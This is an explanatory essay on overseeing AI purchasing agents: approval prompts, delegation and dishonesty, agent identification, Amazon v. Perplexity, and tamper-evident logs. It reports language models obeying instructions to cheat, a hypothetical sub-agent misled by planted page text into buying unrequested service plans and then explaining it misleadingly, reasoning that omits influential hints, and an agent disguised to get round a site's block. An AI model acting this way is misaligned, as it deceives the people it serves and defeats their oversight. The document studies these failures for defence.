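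The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than in their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most of the prompts in its product with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

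People who tire of prompts can also switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either turned on a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Bucci considers this a rational response to a system that requires approval for every action regardless of its consequences. But the agent then has broad authority that the user granted only to stop the interruptions.

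Users also tend to review fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything itself about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it differently rather than less. Interrupting works for a long coding job, where a person can notice a mistake and stop the agent, but it would be little use for an order that goes through in a second.

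Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Developers may reject some plans as a matter of taste, so this doesn't show that people are 13 times better at noticing danger in plans. But it does suggest that they think harder when asked once about what the agent should do than when asked repeatedly about how it should do it.

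Even an attentive approver depends on whoever prepares the question. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems that filter records and draft decisions with the officials who did this for Chinese emperors. In the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began as messengers and came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. This gave them control over what he decided about, although he kept the right to decide. Niu argues that approving a polished draft without checking it becomes the rational choice when approval takes less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind the draft. The manager on the train was in this position, because she would have had to find the order herself to learn what €1,490 would buy.

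In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that people should concentrate their attention on the moments before an agent does something consequential or hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the act affects people other than the user. They examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints were, while 37 clearly described monitoring records. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers may have controls they haven't published, but buyers may have trouble finding out when an agent will stop and ask.

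### Vague goals and dishonest agents

Principals sometimes prefer not to know what an agent is about to do, although approval prompts are designed on the assumption that they want to know. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without telling it to.

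In their first experiment, 597 participants saw ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one US cent for each point reported, so honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
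|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program, from rules | Chose what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| A program, from examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of training data | About 50% |
| A program, from a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. About half delegated, and the results were very similar. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of explicitly requesting a lie. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" makes a person face the lie, which they can avoid by turning a dial towards profit and letting the machine misreport the roll.

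The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories.

In another experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They said about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people.

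The agents' responses differed much more. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 people, who earned money for following them, and to language models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed instructions to cheat fully 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. A further experiment taxed earnings and gave the tax to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Across the two tasks, people obeyed about 25–40% of the fully dishonest instructions and models obeyed about 60–95%.

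Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong helped somewhat. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's message, worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only measure that stopped three of the four models from cheating most of the time. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The findings about what people ask for don't depend on the model.

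How the office manager gives instructions matters, as well as how vague they are. People who had to put their request into words were about as honest as those who wrote rules, so a typed sentence is probably safer than a slider marked "save more". Suppose she moves such a slider to its maximum, and the agent tells Supplier A that the office is a school to get an education discount. She didn't ask for the lie or know about it. On Matthias's argument, she might not be responsible, because she didn't know. But she didn't know partly because she chose a goal that left the means open, and if people are responsible for the act of delegating, that choice counts against her.

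She can reduce the risk by forbidding, in her instructions, the kinds of dishonesty likely to come up in a purchase, such as false statements about the office or about rival offers. The agent should also show her any unusual claim it plans to make in the office's name. It would then be hard to believe her if she later said she didn't know about the claim.

### When the principal can no longer step in

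An approval process needs someone who can answer. Suppose a woman's agent pays her bills, renews her subscriptions and reorders her medicines, and she has a stroke and can no longer answer. Her credentials are still valid and she hasn't revoked anything, so the agent carries on. There may be nobody else with the authority to redirect it.

Bucci proposes that when an agent takes an action, the system should check whether the person who granted it authority can still authorise, redirect, revoke or confirm that action.

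| State of the principal | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Accept new instructions |
| Temporarily unavailable | Continue within its existing limits |
| Impaired | Take only the actions the principal approved in advance for this state, and hold new instructions |
| Unresponsive | Act under a person the principal named in advance |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under the legally appointed person, guided by the principal's earlier wishes |

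The third state is the hardest to handle, because the principal still gives instructions but may no longer be able to judge them. Ordinary credentials don't help, since her instructions would still pass as valid. Bucci suggests that software could infer the state from her presence, her responsiveness and changes in her habits, but leaves open who should have the authority to decide. A wrong inference could lock a competent person out of her own money, and watching her closely enough to make the inference would be intrusive.

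A simpler arrangement would cover many cases. The principal names a deputy who can pause or revoke the agent's authority, and lists the payments that must continue, such as rent and medicines. All other authority expires unless she renews it every few weeks. The office needs a similar arrangement for the laptop order. If the manager falls ill on Monday, a colleague should be able to stop the order, so the office, and not just the manager's personal account, needs the power to revoke the agent's authority.

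### Sorting the laptop actions

The office can decide which actions need approval by asking three questions about each action that the grant allows:

1. Could it harm someone who hasn't agreed to the risk? If so, a person decides beforehand.
2. If not, can the office undo it, and would it notice a mistake in time? If so, the agent goes ahead and someone checks the result later.
3. If the office can't undo it, how much could it lose over the whole job? Up to a small allowance, say €50, the agent goes ahead and reports what it did. Above that, a person decides beforehand.

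| Action | Effect on others | Can the office undo it? | Possible loss | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | None | Nothing to undo | None | The agent |
| Order a returnable €1,200 laptop | None | Yes, within 14 days | Return postage | The agent, with a later check |
| Pay €15 for faster delivery | None | No | €15 | The agent, with a report |
| Give the supplier employees' home addresses | Loss of privacy | No | Hard to price | A person |
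| Add service plans to three laptops | None | No | €870 | The manager |

Like the total spending cap, the allowance has to cover the whole job, or the agent could use it again for every order.

A rough calculation shows why the list of approvals should be short. Let p be the chance that an action is a mistake, d the chance that the approver catches it, L the loss and c the cost of the approver's time. Asking is worthwhile if:

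p × d × L > c

Assume that an extra the manager didn't request has a 50% chance of being unwanted, and that she catches mistakes as often as the testers did early in their sessions, about 17% of the time. Asking her about the plans is then worth 0.5 × 0.17 × €870, or about €74. For a returnable laptop with a 5% chance of a mistake and €20 in return postage, asking is worth 17 cents, less than her time costs. If the agent first asked about 50 small purchases like this and her attention fell as the testers' did, asking about the plans would be worth only about €22. The coding study can't predict how well an office manager reads purchase requests, but her attention would probably also fall as requests piled up. The formula also shouldn't decide cases under the first question, because the office would be weighing its own time against somebody else's loss.

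The office's rule contains the line "other_items: none", so its software would refuse the plans without asking anyone. An office that sometimes wants service plans could drop that line and use the three questions to decide whether a person must approve them. If the sub-agent then tried to add the plans, the software would hold all three orders and send the manager one request: "Supplier A has added service plans you did not ask for. They cost €870 in total and are non-refundable. Buy the laptops alone for €3,600, or buy both for €4,470?"

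The sub-agent shouldn't write that request, because it has read the planted text and might describe the plans as compulsory. Conventional software can fill in the items and prices from the order itself. If the manager doesn't reply, the software treats her silence as a refusal of the plans and lets the agent order only the laptops. If she chooses to buy both, she knows the price and the terms and has a cheaper option on the same screen, so the office can fairly ask her to explain the €870.

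## Telling other parties whose agent it is

The manager knows which agent she is using and what she told it to do, but Supplier A doesn't. It receives a request to buy three laptops through the office's account, which could have come from a member of staff, the office's agent or a thief's program. The supplier might want to know four things before accepting the order.

| Question | Why it matters to the supplier |
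|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | Planted text can mislead an agent, and a faulty one can place many orders quickly |
| Who supplies it? | The supplier needs someone to contact about a fault |
| Does anyone answer for it? | Somebody has to pay, and to explain an order that looks wrong |
| What may it do? | An order outside the agent's authority can end in a dispute |

A website that shows prices to everybody can serve an anonymous agent at little risk. A shop that ships €3,600 of laptops before payment has more reason to ask whose agent it is dealing with. Even then, it may not need a name, because cryptographic methods can prove that somebody is responsible for an agent without revealing who.

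The question "which agent is this?" can also be about the software, one running copy of it (an instance), or the principal. Thousands of offices might use the same purchasing software. If one version tends to accept unwanted extras, the supplier needs to identify the software to spot other orders with the same fault. If a single instance is ordering every two minutes, the supplier needs to identify that instance to block it without shutting out other customers. To send an invoice, the supplier needs to identify the principal, which is the office.

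### From self-description to agent identifiers

Programs have long described themselves to websites in a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request. Amazon's terms require shopping agents to include identifying text in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. But a program can send any text it likes, so the text reliably identifies only agents whose makers are honest.

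Alan Chan and colleagues proposed something more informative in two papers from 2024. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes agent identifiers, which would show that an AI agent is taking part in an interaction and could include details of the system and the parties behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* attaches an identifier to a particular instance, such as one chat session, and links it to information such as safety certifications. Chan and colleagues compare this to an identifier for one Boeing 747, which lets people look up both that plane and what is known about others of the same type. They think identifiers are most justified where an AI system can have large effects, for example by making payments.

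With such an identifier, Supplier A could look up known faults in the software and find out whom to contact. But the information is only as reliable as whoever provided it. A dishonest agent could also copy an honest agent's identifier, so the supplier still needs evidence that the identifier belongs to the agent using it.

### Signed requests with Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way to provide that evidence, and an IETF working group took it up in 2025. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard for signing parts of a web request. It works like this:

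1. The agent's provider creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key on its website.
2. The agent, or a server working with it, signs a request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site that should receive the request, and has an expiry time.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

In simplified form, the signed information for the laptop order might be:

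```
agent operator: purchasing-agent.example
receiving site: supplier-a.example
created: Monday 10:00
expires: Monday 10:05
key: k7
```

A thief who copies this request can't use it at Supplier B, because the signature covers Supplier A's name. The thief could resend it to Supplier A before 10:05, unless the request also contains a one-time number and the supplier checks for repeats. The basic signature doesn't have to cover the contents of the order. If it covers only the supplier's name, someone who can alter the request in transit could add a service plan without invalidating the signature.

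A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's private key signed a request for this site. If one key serves all of a provider's customers, the signature doesn't identify the running copy or the office behind it. An office that runs its own agent could publish its own key, and the signature would then identify the principal. But a fraudster can also register a website and publish a key, so the supplier still has to decide which operators it trusts. Small shops will probably leave that decision to companies that filter web traffic, such as Cloudflare, whose engineers helped write the proposal. That would give those companies considerable influence over which agents can use the web.

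Agents that run on a user's own computer are harder to identify by signature, because the user could extract a key stored there and use it to sign requests from other software. The provider could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but it would then learn which sites the agent visits.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, but Visa vets participating agents and makes their public keys available to merchants. Supplier A can therefore rely on Visa's list instead of investigating every operator itself. The signature includes a label showing whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay, and a one-time number to prevent a signed request from being reused. The agent can also send payment details and information that helps the merchant recognise a returning customer.

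Visa calls part of this the agent's "intent", meaning that the agent has come to look at or buy something. It isn't evidence of what the manager asked for, so an approved agent misled by planted text could still order a service plan. The payment details may lead the supplier to the office's card but, like a mandate, they don't show whether the manager was allowed to use it.

| Mechanism | What a successful check shows | What remains unknown |
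|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What the software claims to be | Whether the claim is true |
| Agent identifier | Which record describes the instance, if something ties it to the request | Whether the record is accurate |
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator's key signed the request | Whether the operator is trustworthy, and usually who the principal is |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa approved the agent, and whether it came to browse or pay | Whether the principal wanted this purchase |

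The supplier can combine these checks with a delegation token or a signed mandate, which show some of what the agent is allowed to do. For a €1,200 laptop bought by card, Visa's approval and a valid payment may be all the supplier needs.

### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, few AI agents reliably told other parties whose agent they were. Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default, to users or third parties, that it was AI. Seven had stable, published user-agent strings and IP address ranges that websites could use to verify their visits. Several others used strings that made them look like the Chrome browser. Unlike most, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests cryptographically.

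The index relies heavily on public documentation, so it can miss agents that identify themselves without their makers announcing it. It also counts products rather than visits, and one popular agent can account for more traffic than twenty obscure ones. Even so, a supplier that receives an unlabeled request can't conclude that a person sent it.

When providers don't identify their agents, it is partly because identified agents are easier to block. Providers may also see no need to announce a tool that does what its user could do by hand. Better signatures won't remove either reason.

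### The US standards work

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products.

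Their open questions include what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that information should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to link the identity to the human who authorised the agent. Besides OAuth, the standards they list include SPIFFE, which gives cryptographic identities to running programs and so could identify agent instances, and SCIM, which lets organisations create and remove identities across many systems.

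NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session on 10 November. In it, Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, still described the demonstration as a planned project, so companies did not yet have a finished guide in late 2026.

The planned project would also help the office more than Supplier A, to which the office's purchasing agent is external. Booth and colleagues initially restrict the project to agents inside organisations, where there is more control over both the agents and the systems they use. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

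### Amazon v. Perplexity

While NIST considered agents inside organisations, a dispute over agents on other companies' websites went to court. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant. Perplexity first released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, and made it generally available on 2 October, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

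When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers analyse them and send back instructions for navigating the site, which the user's browser carries out. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, and this detail later decided the appeal.

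Amazon objected that the Assistant was entering customers' accounts without identifying itself. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the agent by presenting Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon wrote that it had asked Perplexity in August to be open about the agent and had blocked the agent when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a version that got around the block. In its complaint, which the blog Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon argues that it needs agents to identify themselves so that it can check that they pose no risk to customers.

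Perplexity replied that users' login details stay on their own devices, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) reports. Perplexity also accused Amazon of denying people the right to have an assistant. It had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and so block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and it lets victims sue. On 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts during the case. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

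The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a rival social network that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. That consent was no longer enough once Facebook withdrew its permission. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

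### The ruling of 4 August

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* sets out their reasoning. To access a computer means to enter it, and the law applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person rather than a tool like the Assistant. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help.

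The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for using an agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The claim under California law was likely to fail for the same reason as the federal one.

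The court's reasoning attributes the access to the user because of where the requests came from, even though Perplexity's servers worked out each step. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that many agents now run on their providers' computers, such as ChatGPT's agent, which has its own virtual machine. If a customer asked one of these agents for a laptop, the court's reasoning could treat the access as the provider's, whereas the same request through Comet would count as her own access, and she might not know that the agents run in different places.

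The judges limited the decision to this product and these two laws. They left open whether a provider would "access" a site if its servers contacted the site directly or it had more control over the agent. They did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the platform refuses, because that question arises only once a court has found that the provider accessed the site. Claims based on contract or tort, the law of civil wrongs, also remain possible. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that, according to a footnote in the ruling, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms with users. The judges were also only assessing Amazon's chances on the evidence so far.

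### What happened next

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as part of a move from hacking law towards contract law. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

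Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (1 December 2026) reports that the judge dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. If the assistant communicates with Amazon differently on those devices, the reasoning from August may not protect Perplexity there.

Amazon had meanwhile begun blocking another agent, Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine. If Meta operates that machine and the machine contacts Amazon directly, Meta couldn't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most.

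### Should the customer's permission override the shop's refusal?

Wu argues that a provider should normally inherit its user's right to enter a site. In agency law, software is an instrument of the person who uses it, and a customer who may log in to Amazon doesn't lose that right by choosing a tool that Amazon dislikes. The provider would lose its inherited right if it used the customer's session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. Wu also doubts that Amazon needs hacking law, since it can close the accounts of customers who break its terms. The record contains no evidence that it has closed any over the Assistant.

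This test is hard to apply because a platform can't see what the customer asked for. Wu answers that the platform can examine the requests reaching its servers and get other evidence through a lawsuit. That might work for a company like Amazon, but a small shop is unlikely to sue just to find out why an agent read its product pages.

Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide which intermediaries it deals with. Constantin reports that Amazon draws a comparison with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shop may have to deal with the complaint when an agent orders the wrong item, and it needs some way to keep hostile software out. Amazon says its own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

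But Amazon also competes with the agents it excludes, and it complains that they bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Commenting on McCarthy's article, Goldman accepts that website operators need power to repel attacks but expects them to claim more than they need. If every site could impose legal risk on visitors through its terms, people would have to check those terms before sending an agent on an ordinary errand.

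Requiring agents to identify themselves is easier to defend than giving platforms a general right to refuse them. Wu argues that disguising the Assistant doesn't turn a customer's purchase into hacking, which seems right. But the disguise makes attribution harder because the Assistant's clicks look to Amazon like the customer's own, as they would if she had shared her password. Identification does the customer little harm unless the shop uses it to exclude her agent, so a duty to disclose would work best with some limit on refusals by dominant platforms.

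The office can avoid most of this dispute by asking Suppliers A and B whether they accept agents before approving them. If Supplier A refuses, the manager can order from it herself or let the agent buy from Supplier B.

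## Keeping records that link an act to its authorisation

Suppose Supplier A accepts orders from agents, and the three orders with service plans go through. Two months later, the finance department notices the €870 and asks for it back. Supplier A replies that the office's own agent ordered the plans, and the manager says she asked only for laptops. Both could be telling the truth. To settle the facts, they need a record of how her instruction led to those orders.

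### What the record has to contain

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes that every entry in an agent's log include an attribution tuple, a fixed list of six items:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

P is the chain from the original principal through each agent. The planner is the agent that selected the action, and the executor is the agent that called the tool. The authority, auth, includes only what every party in the chain was allowed to do at that moment. C_eval lists the rules the system checked and the results.

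Resolving a dispute also requires knowing what the agent did. Besanson records this in the surrounding log entry, along with the state before and after the action. Surapani and colleagues would add the instruction behind each call, the tool's inputs and outputs, any approval, and provenance links, which connect an action to the data that led to it. They warn that these links take the most resources to record and search.

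Combining the two proposals, the entry for the second laptop order might look like this:

```
entry: 61-2
time: Monday 10:04:12
principal: the office
requested_by: office manager
request: "Replace three laptops by Friday. Use Supplier A or B.
          At most €1,500 per order and €4,500 in total."
chain: office > purchasing-agent > ordering-sub-agent
planned_by: purchasing-agent (laptop)
            ordering-sub-agent (service plan)
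executed_by: ordering-sub-agent
tool: place_order at Supplier A
inputs: 1 laptop, €1,200
        1 service plan, €290, non-refundable
grant: no. 61, version 1, valid at 10:04:12
spent_before_this_order: €1,490 of €4,500
authority: place_order, Supplier A or B, up to €1,500
checks: supplier passed, order cap passed, total cap passed
approval: none required, none requested
material_read: Supplier A's offer page (copy 14)
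               laptop buying guide (copy 15)
software: model version 3.2, rules version 5
result: accepted, supplier's order number A-7731
```

With this entry, an investigator can see that the manager's request didn't mention service plans, that the sub-agent added one, and that no check covered extra items. If copy 15 contains the planted text, the investigator also has a likely explanation, but establishing the cause takes more work. Without the saved copies, the log would show three valid orders but not where the plans came from.

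This works only if the log keeps the sub-agent's own entries. Besanson therefore wants the log to be a tree, with each sub-agent's entries attached to the hand-over that started its work. If the purchasing agent kept only a summary such as "three laptops ordered", nobody could later find out which agent had added the plans.

Software can check a log like this. Besanson built a checker that tests whether the system applied every relevant rule at a suitable point, whether it responded to violations as specified, and whether each action leads back to a principal with authority. The checker needs no access to the model or its prompts. As Besanson acknowledges, it can't test whether the rules themselves are right, so the laptop order would pass. Besanson has run it only on logs from a simulated purchasing task, which are probably tidier than a real office's logs.

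### Why an activity log is not enough

An ordinary activity log might contain only this line for the same order:

```
10:04:12  ordering-sub-agent  place_order  €1,490  accepted
```

The line is accurate, but it doesn't identify the grant that allowed the order. If the manager had revoked the grant at 10:00, the line would be identical.

The office may have a record of the grant elsewhere, but Bucci points out that authorisation records and execution records usually sit in separate systems with no cryptographic link between them. Only someone who controls both systems can combine the records, and an outsider has to trust the result. A reviewer then can't establish that the sub-agent acted under this grant while it was still valid. Temporary agents make the problem worse because their records can disappear when they finish.

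A record can also mislead after it moves to another organisation. Supplier A might mark an order "approved" when the payment clears, and the office's auditor might take this to mean that the manager approved the purchase. Bucci calls this semantic drift. A shared format doesn't prevent it unless both organisations also agree on what the terms mean.

### One signature for the grant and the order

The office could add a grant number to every log line, but anyone able to edit the log could change the number. A digital signature gives better evidence, provided it covers the grant and the order together. In the attack Bucci describes, someone was able to attach a different request to valid permissions because the system had signed the two separately.

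Suppose the office has grant 61 for laptops and grant 62 for up to €200 of stationery. An attacker gets the stationery agent to sign an order for a €1,400 printer, then sends that order to the supplier with a copy of grant 61. If the supplier checks only that each document has a valid signature, it will find nothing wrong, because neither signature shows that the two documents belong together.

```
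separate signatures:   sign(grant 61)   sign(order)
joint signature:       sign(grant 61 + order)
```

A joint signature becomes invalid if either document is replaced. In the case Bucci describes, the joint signature also ensured that anyone able to check one document also had the other. The supplier still has to check that the grant allows the order and that the signer is the agent named in the grant.

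A human approval also needs to be linked to the exact action it authorises. Blackburn and colleagues describe payments in which staff approve one version on a screen and the system sends another. They propose tying the approval to a transaction digest, which is a hash of the payer, payee, amount, currency, time limit and other details. If any of these details changes, so does the hash. The system has to write the details in a fixed format before hashing them, because "€1,490" and "1490.00 EUR" would produce different hashes.

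Most of the details that Blackburn and colleagues list concern the payment. For the laptop order, the office would also need to include the items. Otherwise, a €1,490 laptop and a €1,200 laptop with a €290 service plan could produce the same digest.

### Hash chains

A signature doesn't protect a log from the person who holds the signing key. If the office runs its own log, it could delete the entry about the service plan or write a new one and sign it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a 32-byte value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. In a hash chain, each new value depends on the previous one:

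```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

If someone removes the service plan from entry 2, h2 changes, and so does h3. An auditor who saved the old h3 will notice the mismatch.

But if nobody outside the office has a copy of h3, the office can change entry 2 and recalculate everything after it. It therefore has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If it does so every evening, it can rewrite Monday's entries only until Monday evening. Surapani and colleagues recommend publishing these hashes in a public log or ledger, because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. Some agent systems already build such chains. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one such system, Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a policy and produces signed, hash-chained records.

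### Merkle trees and the 640-byte proof

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove that a log contains a particular entry. Suppose the log has a million entries and Supplier A wants proof that it includes the laptop order, which is halfway through. To connect that order to the latest hash, the office would have to hand over the 500,000 entries that came after it, most of which have nothing to do with Supplier A.

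A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With four entries, it looks like this:

```
a = H(entry 1)    b = H(entry 2)    c = H(entry 3)    d = H(entry 4)

ab = H(a, b)      cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)
```

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the office gives the supplier entry 2 and the hashes a and cd. The supplier calculates b from the entry, then ab from a and b, then the root from ab and cd. If the result matches the root the office published earlier, entry 2 was in the log at that time. The supplier doesn't have to see the other three entries.

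Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof and doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. A proof for one entry among a million therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and a proof for one among two million takes 21 hashes.

The supplier could try to guess the contents of a neighbouring entry and test the guess against that entry's hash. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

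A dishonest office could also keep two versions of the log and show one root to the supplier and another to the auditor. Independent witnesses make this harder. Each witness checks that the new root extends the last one it saw, then signs it. If the supplier and the auditor accept only roots with enough witness signatures, the office would need several witnesses to collude with it.

### Receipts from the other side

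All these methods still leave the office, or the company that runs its agent, to write the log. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that a faulty or compromised agent can omit, alter or invent its own entries, and that the operator may have no independent way to notice. Figuera proposes that the service receiving the agent's request should produce the record. In the laptop purchase, that would work as follows:

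1. The sub-agent sends its order to Supplier A with its access token.
2. Supplier A writes a receipt describing the order it received and signs it with its own key.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the office can read it.
4. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a public Merkle log with witnesses.
5. The office uses a reference from the token to find the receipt, then compares it with its own log.

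If the agent's log contains three orders and the office finds four receipts, the log is missing an order. The office can discover this without trusting the agent or the company that operates it.

The supplier also needs evidence, because it could lose a dispute if the office denied placing the order. It should keep the order with the agent's joint signature, while the office keeps the supplier's signed receipt. Neither could then change its account without contradicting its own signature. The entry for the second order would get four more lines:

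```
signature: ordering-sub-agent, over grant 61 and order A-7731
previous_entry_hash: 9c41...
log_root: sent to the auditor on Monday at 18:00
supplier_receipt: signed by Supplier A, 10:04:13
```

The office can add the last two only after the order, so it would store them beside the original entry instead of changing it.

Figuera analysed the security of this design and timed its cryptographic steps, but that doesn't establish whether suppliers would use it. A small shop has little reason to run the software for one customer, and a dishonest shop could withhold a receipt or issue a false one. The receipt also covers only what reached the supplier, so it can prove that the sub-agent ordered a service plan but not why.

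### What an intact record cannot prove

A Merkle proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that the log is complete. If the sub-agent places a fourth order through a browser that isn't connected to the logging system, every hash in the log will still match. A supplier's receipt could reveal the order, but if neither side records it, no calculation can recover it. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges a similar weakness in systems that check tool calls, since an attacker who fully controls the software running the agent can bypass the check. Besanson therefore requires that no action can bypass the checkpoints. The log can't prove that this requirement is met, so an auditor has to inspect how the system is built.

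An entry can also be false from the start. If a thief sends the agent a message in the manager's name, the log may record a request she never made. The system in *aiAuthZ* tries to prevent this by using a keyed hash to check who sent each incoming message. In the paper's tests, this check stopped impersonation attempts that rules about the agent's actions alone had missed. The check wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the manager's key.

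Even a true, unaltered entry may not support the conclusion someone draws from it. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports separately whether a record is structurally intact and whether it supports the claim based on it. The manager's "yes" on the train, for example, proves only that she approved the text on her phone, so the record should include both her answer and exactly what she saw.

### The model's own explanation

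An investigator could ask the sub-agent why it bought the plans. It might reply that they offered good protection for the office's equipment, which sounds sensible but omits the planted text. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also produce the explanation used to justify the act. An explanation written afterwards is a new output from the model, and nothing guarantees that it matches how the model came to place the order.

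Many models also write out reasoning before they act, which investigators could treat as a record made at the time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete such reasoning is. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

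The planted text in the laptop case resembles such a hint, because it can change what the agent does without appearing in the agent's account. Newer models may do better, and a long purchase may require more written reasoning than a multiple-choice question. But the results are bad enough that an agent's failure to mention the planted text shouldn't count as evidence that the text had no effect.

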